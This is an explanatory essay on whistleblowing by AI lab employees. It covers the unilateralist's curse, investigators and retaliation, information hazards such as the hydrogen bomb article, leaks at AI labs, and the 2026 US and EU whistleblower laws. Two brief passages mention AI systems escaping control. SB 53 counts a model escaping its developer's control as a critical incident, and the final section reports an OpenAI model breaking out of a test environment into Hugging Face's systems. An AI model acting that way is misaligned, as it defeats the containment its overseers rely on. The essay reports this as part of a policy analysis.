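Fear of retaliation deters mistaken disclosures as well as accurate ones, so a law that reduces this fear will also lead to more mistaken disclosures. Many countries have passed such laws anyway, and these usually require only that the employee reasonably believed the disclosure was true. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) cites a comparison of 23 countries in which employees often kept their protection even when nobody had misbehaved.

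### Evidence, interests and costs

Insiders already hold evidence that an inspector would have to search for. To discover that a lab dropped its hardest safety tests, a regulator would need to know that the tests existed, ask for the right records and understand them. The person who ran the tests knows all this. Outsiders may not even notice there is something to look for. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a complaint that a Facebook advertising tool let employers show job adverts only to men. The women affected were hard to find because people can't see which adverts a website has not shown them.

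The employer is also a poor judge of a complaint about itself. In Ercole's model of the National Health Service, a manager weighs the cost of investigating a report now against the harm the investigation would prevent, mostly in later years. A manager who values each year at 90% of the one before counts nine years' worth of future harm, but one who expects to leave soon and values each year at 50% of the one before counts only one year's worth. A manager can therefore close a report without wanting to hide wrongdoing. Some do want to hide it, and Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, show how guilty managers can use an internal channel to find the employee who knows and offer benefits in return for silence. They conclude that reward programmes should not require people to report internally first.

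Finally, the benefits of whistleblowing go mostly to people other than the whistleblower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that fraud in large US corporations, including undetected fraud, cost about $360 billion a year between 1996 and 2004. An employee who exposes one of these frauds may lose their career and recover almost none of the money. Employees who weigh only their own gains and losses will report too rarely, and protection reduces the losses that the employer imposes.

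These arguments do not resolve the unilateralist's curse. If fifty people have read the same file, the employee who acts on it may be the one who misjudged it most, even if the evidence is good and the employer is biased.

### An investigator between the report and its consequences

An employee who reports to a body that can check the claim still acts alone, but asks other people to decide the matter instead of deciding it for everyone by publishing a document. The investigator can question the team that may have fixed the problem, hear from the accused managers, and drop the case before the public learns of it.

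A small extension of Bostrom and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. Suppose an investigator acts on 5% of harmful reports and 70% of useful ones, and opens only one investigation no matter how many people report the same thing. Suppose also that the employees make the same errors as before and have nothing to fear.

| People who could disclose | Harmful disclosure (V* = −1): published | Harmful disclosure: investigator acts on it | Useful disclosure (V* = +1): not published | Useful disclosure: investigator does not act |
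|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.8% | 16% | 41% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 5% | Almost 0% | 30% |

With an investigator, the chance that a harmful report has consequences is at most 5%, no matter how many people could make it. But almost a third of useful reports have no consequences, even in a large group.

The investigator can also replace fear as a way to prevent mistakes. When a sole witness faces a personal penalty of 2, a useful disclosure doesn't happen 84% of the time. If the law removes that penalty and an investigator checks the report, the failure rate falls to 41%, and the risk of acting on a harmful report stays below 1%.

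These figures depend on the investigator collecting evidence independently. If the investigator reads only the employee's document and it is misleading, both will probably make the same mistake. The figures also depend on the employee accepting the answer, at least when the investigation was competent. If an employee takes a rejected claim to five separate bodies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly acting on it, there is a 23% chance that at least one will do so, which recreates the curse among investigators instead of employees.

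### When the check fails

The earlier rule for deciding how sure an employee must be can include an investigator. Let t be the chance that the investigator acts on a true claim, e the chance that they act on a false one, and I the harm that the investigation does in either case. With p, B and H as before, a report is worthwhile on average if

p × (tB − I) > (1 − p) × (eH + I)

If a false accusation in the newspaper story does three times as much harm as a true one does good (B = 100, H = 300), publication requires 75% confidence. A report to an investigator with t = 70%, e = 5% and I = 5 requires only 24%.

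A slow investigation reduces the benefit, B, because the harm continues in the meantime. If half the benefit is lost, the required confidence rises to 40%. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) mentions a British breast surgeon who performed unnecessary and damaging operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years before anyone stopped him. British banks mis-sold so much payment protection insurance before regulators stepped in that the compensation ran to billions of pounds. An AI lab may release a model within weeks, so a year-long investigation could be accurate but finish too late to be useful.

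A powerless investigator is worse. If t falls to 10%, the employee needs 80% confidence, more than for publication. A captured investigator, who serves the organisation under investigation, is also worse. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues argue that a formal complaint at a typical company goes to the human resources department, whose job is to protect the company. Ercole gives the example of the Countess of Chester Hospital, where consultants reported a nurse over the deaths of newborn babies. Executives sent the consultants to mediation with the nurse and made them apologise to her in writing.

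The investigation can also do damage by leading to an innocent person's suspension, delaying a useful product or exposing a dangerous document to more readers. If I rises from 5 to 30, the employee needs 53% confidence. Ercole adds that treating a whole team as suspects from the start gives potential witnesses a reason to keep quiet. He recommends first finding out whether the problem involves one person or many, and telling the team before asking for testimony.

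A careless investigation can even discredit later whistleblowers. A new manager who opens the files sees only that earlier reports were "unsubstantiated", and can't tell whether anyone looked into them. In Ercole's model, each such entry multiplies the odds that the organisation's staff generally make genuine reports by

Λ = (1 − ι × q_H) / (1 − ι × q_L)

Here q_H is the share of genuine reports in an organisation where most are genuine, q_L is the share where few are, and ι is the share of "unsubstantiated" entries that managers believe followed a real investigation. If the values are 80%, 30% and 50%, Λ is about 0.71. After five such entries, a manager who started out undecided will think there is only a 15% chance that the staff are reliable, even if nobody investigated any of the reports. The effect is strongest where managers trust the investigators most.

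In Ercole's model, a whistleblower reports only if the chance of acceptance exceeds (P + c) / (B + P), where P is the punishment after a rejected report, c the burden of reporting and B the personal benefit if managers accept the report. Protection against dismissal reduces P and so brings in more reports, but managers who were going to reject them still will. Ercole therefore judges reforms by how many reports lead to a confirmed finding. He proposes immunity for colleagues who come forward to support a report, quick investigation of suspected conspiracies against whistleblowers, and publication of what each hospital trust did with its reports and what happened afterwards. Immunity could matter at AI labs too, since between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had taken part in the wrongdoing.

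### Why a regulator should not act on every report

Even a fast, honest and powerful investigator can expose the person who reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an authority, a suspect and a witness whose reports nobody can verify. The suspect can threaten to punish the witness if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, any intervention proves that the witness talked. The suspect then has to punish only a witness who reported, so the threat is easy to make. It frightens witnesses into silence, and the authority receives no reports to act on.

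An authority can make it harder to tell who reported by deliberately intervening sometimes without a report and sometimes ignoring one. Suppose a regulator inspects 80% of labs after a report and 30% of labs without one, and a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain employee has reported the lab. When the inspectors arrive, the manager's suspicion should rise to only 40%, instead of the 100% it would reach if the regulator inspected only after reports. If the manager punishes the employee anyway, there is a 60% chance that the employee reported nothing.

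Noise can help even a sole witness. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed cases published by a British whistleblowing charity and found that usually only a handful of people knew about the wrongdoing, and sometimes only one, so a whistleblower could not hide among many others who knew. Routine inspections give the employer another explanation for the inspectors' arrival. But the regulator in this example ignores a fifth of its reports and spends time on labs that nobody has complained about. It could hardly ignore reports of imminent danger at random, so noise suits slow problems, such as poor record-keeping, better than urgent ones, such as a release planned for tomorrow.

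### Rewards and false reports

Some programmes pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and economics, finds that in theory rewards give people stronger reasons to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects. The obvious worry is that people will invent claims for money.

Buccirossi and colleagues model two court cases, one against the company and a possible second one against a whistleblower accused of lying. In a simplified version, a whistleblower receives a reward if the company loses in court and pays an equal penalty if it wins, so reporting is profitable only if the company is more likely to lose than win. A court that convicts 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones therefore encourages honest reports and deters invented ones. If the court requires so much proof that it convicts only 40% of the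 guilty, honest people stay silent too. If it requires so little that it convicts 60% of the innocent, people can also profit from lying.

Whistleblowers who face retaliation need a reward large enough to make up for a lost career. But a larger reward also encourages false reports, so the penalty for lying must rise too. In the model, only making courts more accurate helps without a trade-off. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward programmes are not viable where courts are unreliable or penalties for false reports are mild.

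Deliberately false reports seem to be rare. An account in FREE Policy Briefs reports very few known cases, all anecdotal, and an article on VoxEU concludes that false reports have not been a major problem in the United States. Both rely on the same 2017 review by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, so they are not independent evidence.

Rewards could make honest mistakes more likely. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks a large reward could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, where a reward works like a negative personal cost, a reward worth 1 raises the chance that a single employee makes a harmful disclosure (V* = −1) from 16% to 50%. Paying only after a successful case reduces the temptation, because an employee who doubts the claim should expect to receive little.

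### An experiment with protected employees

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested whistleblower protection in a laboratory game in which an employer decided whether to misbehave, an employee decided whether to report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. In one version the employer could dismiss any employee, and in another the employer could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report, whether true or false. Some employees were less productive than the replacements the employer could hire, which gave them a reason to file a report even if they had seen nothing wrong.

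The researchers' theory predicted that protecting employees would lead to more reports, including some false ones, and that prosecutors would catch more misbehaviour and employers would misbehave less. Protected employees did report more misbehaviour, but detection did not improve, and misbehaviour rarely fell. Prosecutors had become less willing to act on reports.

The two effects can cancel out. If employees report half of all misbehaviour and prosecutors investigate 90% of those reports, prosecutors end up investigating 45% of the misbehaviour. If protection raises reporting to 75% but prosecutors then investigate only 60% of the reports, the result is still 45%. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

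*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, attributed the prosecutors' reluctance to false reports. It also found that the problem was smaller under "fact-based" protection, which is harder to obtain than protection based on belief. The 2020 paper, a substantial revision, added two versions of the game to examine the prosecutors' behaviour and concluded that false reports could not fully explain it. Stricter conditions for protection may therefore help less than the 2017 paper suggested. The 2020 paper's main results were similar in two further versions of the game, in which employers had no economic reason to replace the less productive employees.

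Every report in the experiment looked plausible to the prosecutor at first. An employee at an AI lab can often attach a test log or name the person who deleted it, which makes a true report easier to recognise, so the experiment is a better guide to vague accusations than to well-documented ones. It also suggests that a government that protects whistleblowers without giving investigators the staff and skill to sort the reports may receive more of them without improving safety.

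### The case against broad protection

Some employees may report to save themselves. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a study of New York City's administration by Anechiarico and Jacobs, who found that some poorly performing employees filed claims to keep their jobs or to harass their supervisors. A manager who has good reason to dismiss someone may hesitate once that person has complained. But a law that protected only people with pure motives would require investigators to judge an employee's character before considering the evidence. The law can instead penalize knowingly false reports, without punishing people who were honestly mistaken.

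Protection may also make colleagues less open with each other. Buccirossi and colleagues cite work by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey on how rewards could damage cooperation and innovation inside firms. At an AI lab, researchers need to speculate freely about how a model might fail. If they think any alarming remark could reach a regulator, they may stop writing such remarks down. The lab would then lose early warnings, and investigators would lose evidence. Stubben and Welch found that firms with busy internal reporting systems faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that frequent reporting need not ruin a company, but they did not measure candour. The risk is probably smaller if investigators distinguish a researcher's guess about a danger from evidence that managers concealed one.

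Security is the most serious objection to protecting disclosures at an AI lab. A law that protected disclosure to anyone would cover an employee who gave a reporter instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, and no later investigation could undo the disclosure. A spy or a rival's informant could claim the same protection. But an exception for everything a company calls secret would be far too wide. Katyal wants whistleblower protection partly because many algorithms are proprietary and therefore hard for outsiders to examine. The case is stronger for protecting reports to a body that can examine secret evidence, keep it secret, and act on it.

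## When a disclosure spreads dangerous technical information

An employee who is right about a lab's misconduct can still do great harm by publishing the proof, if it contains dangerous technical information. Such a disclosure creates an *information hazard*, a risk that arises because true information spreads. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse.

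### Five kinds of harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts these risks by the form the information takes and by the harm it does, so one document can fall into several categories. Five kinds of harm matter most at an AI lab.

A disclosure spreads dangerous technical information most directly when it includes a method or a model's weights. Bostrom calls this a *data hazard*, and his examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Anyone with an AI model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the research, and can often remove its safeguards.

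A disclosure can also do harm by showing that something is possible, which is called an *idea hazard*. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, others know that their own efforts could succeed, even if they learn nothing about the design. A report that a secret model can find flaws in well-defended software might encourage a rival in the same way.

Even public information can become more dangerous when someone points to it, a risk Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. People who want to do harm have many options, most of them poor, and a warning about the most promising ones saves them the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

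Revealing a security weakness creates an *enemy hazard*, because it makes an opponent stronger. An employee who complains in public that the lab protects its weights badly also alerts thieves to the weakness. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and shared it inside the company.

Finally, a disclosure can speed up rivals. Bostrom calls this a *competitiveness hazard*. The loss may fall only on the lab, while its competitors and their customers gain. But the disclosure harms everyone if the rival is less careful or if all the labs start to hurry. Labs also contribute to this problem themselves when they develop new methods faster but can't keep them secret for long. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation of technology. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides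 get more destructive weapons sooner.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had little scientific training and no security clearance, so he was neither an insider nor a whistleblower. The historian Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, traces the article to a book in which a former head of a weapons laboratory complained that secrecy had prevented public debate about the hydrogen bomb, but left out the one central fact that was still secret. Morland set out to find that fact. He thought secrecy made citizens leave nuclear policy to experts, and he hoped that breaking the secrecy would build opposition to the weapons.

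Howard Morland read public sources, including children's encyclopedias, toured weapons plants with official permission, and figured out roughly how the main parts of a hydrogen bomb work together. A draft of his article reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors of The Progressive not to publish it. When they ignored him, he sent it to the Department of Energy. Rathjens was also acting alone, but he referred the question of whether to publish to people who could check the article.

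Officials told the editors that they objected only to certain technical passages and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused and said they would publish unless a court stopped them. Erwin Knoll, the editor, was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country, because it would show that American security did not depend on secrecy.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, federal judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction that blocked a magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb until the case was decided. He thought the article might spare a medium-sized country years of fruitless research, though it would not let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. As an example of how research can stall, he cited French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a simple idea about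 chain reactions, a mistake that nobody noticed for about a year.

The magazine argued that the facts were already public. Warren replied that recognising and combining the relevant facts had taken skill, and that he could not find some of the article's concepts in any public source. An AI lab employee who assembles a dangerous method from harmless-looking documents could make the same mistake as the magazine.

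Warren also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, which people could repair later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He saw no plausible reason the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy. Even Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

The injunction lasted about six months, and during that time the government itself gave information away. A researcher found mistakenly declassified reports on hydrogen bomb design in the Los Alamos library. Scientists at another laboratory complained that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed that Morland was right. Then in September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter from a hobbyist who had worked out his own design. That was enough to defeat the government's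 effort, which depended on stopping every publisher.

The government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, though Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent.

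The article does not seem to have spread the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein found that no new country developed one during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Besides the idea, a country needed the materials, experience with simpler atomic bombs and a large trained workforce, which were all much harder to get. India claimed a successful test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, but no public evidence links either programme to Morland. The article could still have saved some government a few months without the public knowing, since weapons designers don't publish where they learned things.

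The benefits of publishing the design are also hard to find. Reporters at Morland's press conference were bored, and many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought he had been rash. Morland believed that he had contributed to a wave of protest that helped close a weapons plant near Denver. He did need the technical work to show that an amateur could discover the secret, but the government's attempt to stop him had largely shown that before he published. Printing the design was therefore not worth the risk, even if it did no damage.

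Judgments about which facts are dangerous can also change. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried more about crude 1940s bomb designs than about hydrogen bombs, because terrorists might be able to build the crude ones. Similarly, a training method that only a few companies can afford today may be usable by many people in five years, and nobody will be able to undo its disclosure.

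### Weights, rumours and accidents at AI labs

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but many outsiders already had approved access, so the leak probably came from outside Meta. It revealed no misconduct. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but hobbyists were soon running versions of the model on ordinary laptops. Two US senators warned that people could use it for fraud, malware and harassment. No serious crime appears to have been traced to the leaked copies, but such tracing became almost impossible after July 2023, when Meta made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, widely available.

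The Q* reports were an insider disclosure. In November 2023, the week OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters cited anonymous sources who said researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The sources linked the discovery to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. If the letter existed, sending it to the board was whistleblowing, and the later disclosure to Reuters was a leak.

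The Q* story contained no usable method, so the main fear was that it would show rivals what to look for. People spent weeks guessing at the technique from the name, and Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggested there was something to find. Competitors later built models that reason step by step through mathematics, but OpenAI had already released its own, o1, in September 2024, which gave them far more to study than the rumour did.

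Anthropic's two exposures in March 2026 were accidents. The first revealed the unreleased model Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company's publishing system made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting, which left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who looked. A draft announcement described Mythos as far ahead of other models at carrying out cyberattacks, but it gave nobody access to the model. Anthropic announced a limited release in April, so the accident gave attackers and rivals only a little extra notice. Another file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which was a small loss of privacy for someone who had nothing to do with the model.

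The accidental release of Claude Code's source code was more useful to outsiders, although it contained no model weights and, according to Anthropic, no sensitive customer data. Nolan reports that a competitor could study how the product directs the underlying model. A security researcher feared that skilled attackers could learn enough about Anthropic's systems to help them get around its safeguards. Both predictions were made on the day the news broke.

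Arab News (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. They reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, though not for cybersecurity purposes. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim. Anthropic said it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor, which makes it harder to classify the group as outsiders. The case most resembles an outside leak, though it involved access to a model rather than a document.

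| Case | Label | What happened | What people only feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Outside leak, source unknown | Meta lost control of the weights | Fraud, malware and harassment |
| Q* reports, 2023 | Insider disclosure | A project's name and rumours about it spread | Rivals would catch up faster |
| Mythos draft, 2026 | Accident | Company plans and a personal detail became public | Attackers and rivals would prepare sooner |
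| Claude Code, 2026 | Accident | About 500,000 lines of code became public | Copying by rivals and attacks on safeguards |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | Outside leak, reportedly through a contractor | Outsiders reportedly used the model | Cyberattacks |

The lack of proven harm is only mildly reassuring. A criminal who uses a leaked model has no reason to say so, and LLaMA was far weaker than the models labs now keep secret. Releasing the weights of a model like Mythos could do much more harm.

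### Does the complaint survive without the detail?

None of these cases involved a whistleblower who had to reveal a dangerous method to expose misconduct. An employee can usually separate the misconduct from the dangerous information by writing out the complaint, then deleting every method, weight file and exploitable detail. If what remains still describes the misconduct, the public does not need the deleted material.

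Suppose a lab has promised not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Its new model completes 34%. Managers remove the tasks on which the model did best, which lowers the score to 18%, and tell the board that the model passed. An employee has the full record.

| What the record contains | What it proves | How others could misuse it | What to do with it |
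|---|---|---|---|
| The promised limit and both scores | The model failed the original test | They learn that the model is capable | Keep |
| Messages ordering the removal of tasks | Managers changed the test after seeing the result | Hardly at all | Keep, without the names of uninvolved staff |
| Instructions that got round the safeguards | The safeguards failed | They could repeat the misuse | Remove |
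| Full records of successful attacks | The 34% score is accurate | They could copy the attacks | Remove, but state that the records exist |
| Names of software with unfixed flaws | Nothing about the managers | They could attack that software | Remove, and make sure the software's makers know |

The whistleblower can still make the full complaint, that managers changed a test after the model failed it and misled the board. Some risk remains because readers learn that the model is good at cyberattacks. If the lab has already released it, criminals may learn which model to try. In a public version, the whistleblower could therefore say that the model failed a safety test without saying which kind.

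A complaint with the dangerous details removed is harder to prove, and the lab may deny it. The employee can then offer the full record to a recipient who can check it and keep it secret, though the law limits which bodies can receive some material. Before publishing even the edited version, the employee would do well to show it to someone who understands how the information could be misused, since the employee may not notice which details are dangerous.

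The earlier rule for deciding whether to disclose can include the hazard. Let q be the chance that the technical content leads to serious harm that would not have happened otherwise, and M the size of that harm. With p, B and H as before, publishing the whole record is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H + q × M

The last term does not depend on p, so it is the same size whether or not the employee is right about the managers. Suppose the employee is 90% sure of the complaint, B is 100 and H is 50. If publishing everything carries a 1% chance (q) of a disaster of size 20,000, its expected value is 90 − 5 − 200, or −115. Suppose removing the technical detail lowers B to 70, because fewer people believe the complaint, but makes q negligible. The expected value is then 63 − 5, or 58. With these invented numbers, publishing everything is better only if q is below about 1 in 740.

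Nobody can estimate such a small probability well, which makes the unilateralist's curse especially dangerous when several employees have the record.

Sometimes little of a disclosure remains after the dangerous details are deleted. An employee might publish a training method because they think all AI research should be open, but the method is not evidence of wrongdoing. Another might publish a way around a safeguard to prove that it is weak. They may be right to complain that managers knew about the weakness and left it in place, but readers can understand that complaint without the instructions.

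### The labs' case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep technical material confidential. Nolan reports that Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Such attackers could do more with stolen weights or a description of a lab's defences. Companies also have less reason to pay for research, including safety research, if competitors can copy it at once. Privacy may also improve internal debate. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings.

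A lab that wants to hide misconduct can give the same reasons for secrecy, and outsiders cannot check them without seeing the secret. Bostrom himself warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power, so they tend to see publication as a threat to national security. Before the *Progressive* case, a member of Congress submitted questions about plutonium production on Morland's behalf, and the Department of Energy classified the questions.

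Some technical facts also belong in public debate. Wellerstein describes how, around 1950, American officials kept technical objections to the hydrogen bomb out of public discussion. Citizens did not hear that their coastal cities were more vulnerable to hydrogen bombs than Soviet cities were, or that building these bombs would slow the production of atomic bombs while the country still had few. No one could have learned how to build a bomb from either fact, and both were reasons to hesitate. Warren's argument about construction details does not apply to facts like these. The public may similarly need to know that an AI lab's safeguard fails half the time, though it does not need to know how to defeat it.

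An employee can test a lab's reason for secrecy by asking what a thief, an attacker or a rival could do with the particular fact. If there is a convincing answer, removing that fact from the complaint should meet the lab's objection. In 1979, the government likewise asked only for certain passages to be removed. If the lab still objects to the edited complaint and cannot name any harm except criticism, it is probably protecting its reputation.

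## Whom to tell, and what protection each route gives

An employee can take a complaint, with the dangerous detail removed, to a manager, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. These recipients differ in what they can check and in how much damage a mistaken complaint could do if it reached them. The choice also affects whether the employer may legally punish the employee, because most whistleblower laws protect a report only if it goes to a recipient on a fixed list. A report for which the law forbids retaliation is called a *protected disclosure*.

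### The laws in force in December 2026

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety do not qualify. State and European laws protect some of the reports that federal law does not.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
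|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can correct the problem |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow safety employee who can correct the problem |
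| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |

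California law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that section 1102.5 also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, but an honest mistake does not remove the protection. The section still lets employers enforce their trade secret rules, so an employee who attaches a secret training method to a report could lose the protection. This is another reason to leave such material out.

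SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a salesperson who sees the test results probably doesn't. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

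Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. It must also brief its officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking those rules violates state law, so any employee in California, including the salesperson, should be able to report it under section 1102.5.

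Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Employees need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and if their employer dismisses or otherwise penalises them after they report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. Someone in San Francisco could use the tool, but the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for a lab employee dismissed in California.

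SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a report to the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement can break the rule even if it silences nobody. One such case led to an $18 million penalty. At an AI lab, the rule could cover an employee who thinks managers misled investors about a failed test, but not one who only thinks the model is unsafe.

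The other rule is an immunity in federal trade-secret law. It protects people from trade-secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not prohibit employers from firing them or cover disclosures to journalists.

### Managers and internal channels

A manager can usually check a claim fastest, because the records and the people who made them are in the same company. The manager may also know a fact that shows an alarming result is harmless. A senior manager can order a new test or delay a release within a day, and confidential information stays inside the company. Internal reporting fails when the manager caused the problem or answers to someone who did.

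California and New York law both protect internal reports, within the limits in the table. The Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation is narrower. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager that the lab deceived investors isn't covered.

Companies can promise more than the law requires, and their published policies differ mainly in scope. OpenAI's policy covers many kinds of misconduct, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its own safety rules. If a lab publishes no policy, former employees may be unable to check the rules after they lose access to internal pages.

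The Information reports that OpenAI's latest revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and could push other companies to do the same. But when AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

A company policy is also weaker than a statute. An employee in California can sue over retaliation that SB 53 or section 1102.5 forbids, but a court might not enforce a company's promise. Before relying on a policy, an employee should check whether a law protects the same report.

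### The board

A board can demand documents from managers, hire outside lawyers and dismiss the chief executive. Many boards meet only a few times a year, but they can hold an emergency meeting within days. Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so reporting to them is unlikely to spread dangerous information.

The board's main weakness is that it learns most of what it knows from the managers it supervises, which is also why a direct report can be so valuable. If managers removed the hardest tasks from a safety test, for example, the directors may learn of it only from an employee. But few directors can judge the test themselves, and they may lack the power to make a decision last, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days.

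None of the US laws in the table mentions boards by name. A court would probably treat a director as someone with authority over the employee or with the power to correct the problem, but an employee should not assume this. The anonymous channel under SB 53 is a safer way to reach the board, because the company must pass those reports on to its directors.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may be best able to check a technical claim. If it already has access to the model, it can repeat a disputed test in days and compare the result with the lab's. But it cannot compel the lab to act, and the lab controls its access. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a lab can use its terms of service to shut out a tester who finds something inconvenient. Evaluators also often sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from telling anyone else what they learn.

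Of the laws in the table, only the EU Directive could protect an employee who reports only to a private evaluator, and only where it would protect a disclosure to the public. The trade-secret immunity does not apply either. An employee who sends an evaluator confidential records without permission is leaking them, even if the evaluator keeps them secret. The employee can avoid this problem by asking managers or the board to commission a new test, and a refusal would be evidence of how seriously they take the concern.

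Evaluators may also discover misconduct. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, describe researchers at an independent organisation who see that a lab reported only its favourable results. These researchers have no contract with the lab, so a law that protects only a lab's employees and contractors may not cover them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

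### Regulators and attorneys general

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can force a lab to hand over evidence. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The same month, California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks (ASPI, *Early Edition*, 2026). An employee who tells a regulator which test to ask about, and who ran it, could make such a demand much more precise.

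An official can also examine a secret without publishing it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports. The summaries could be the first official evidence of how often safety staff at AI labs report concerns, though they may not show how often those concerns are right.

Regulators tend to be slow. The FTC issued subpoenas about three months after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The EU Directive gives authorities three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done or plan to do, or six in justified cases. A lab could release a model and replace it in that time. Regulators may also lack staff who understand the evidence, or authority over conduct that is legal.

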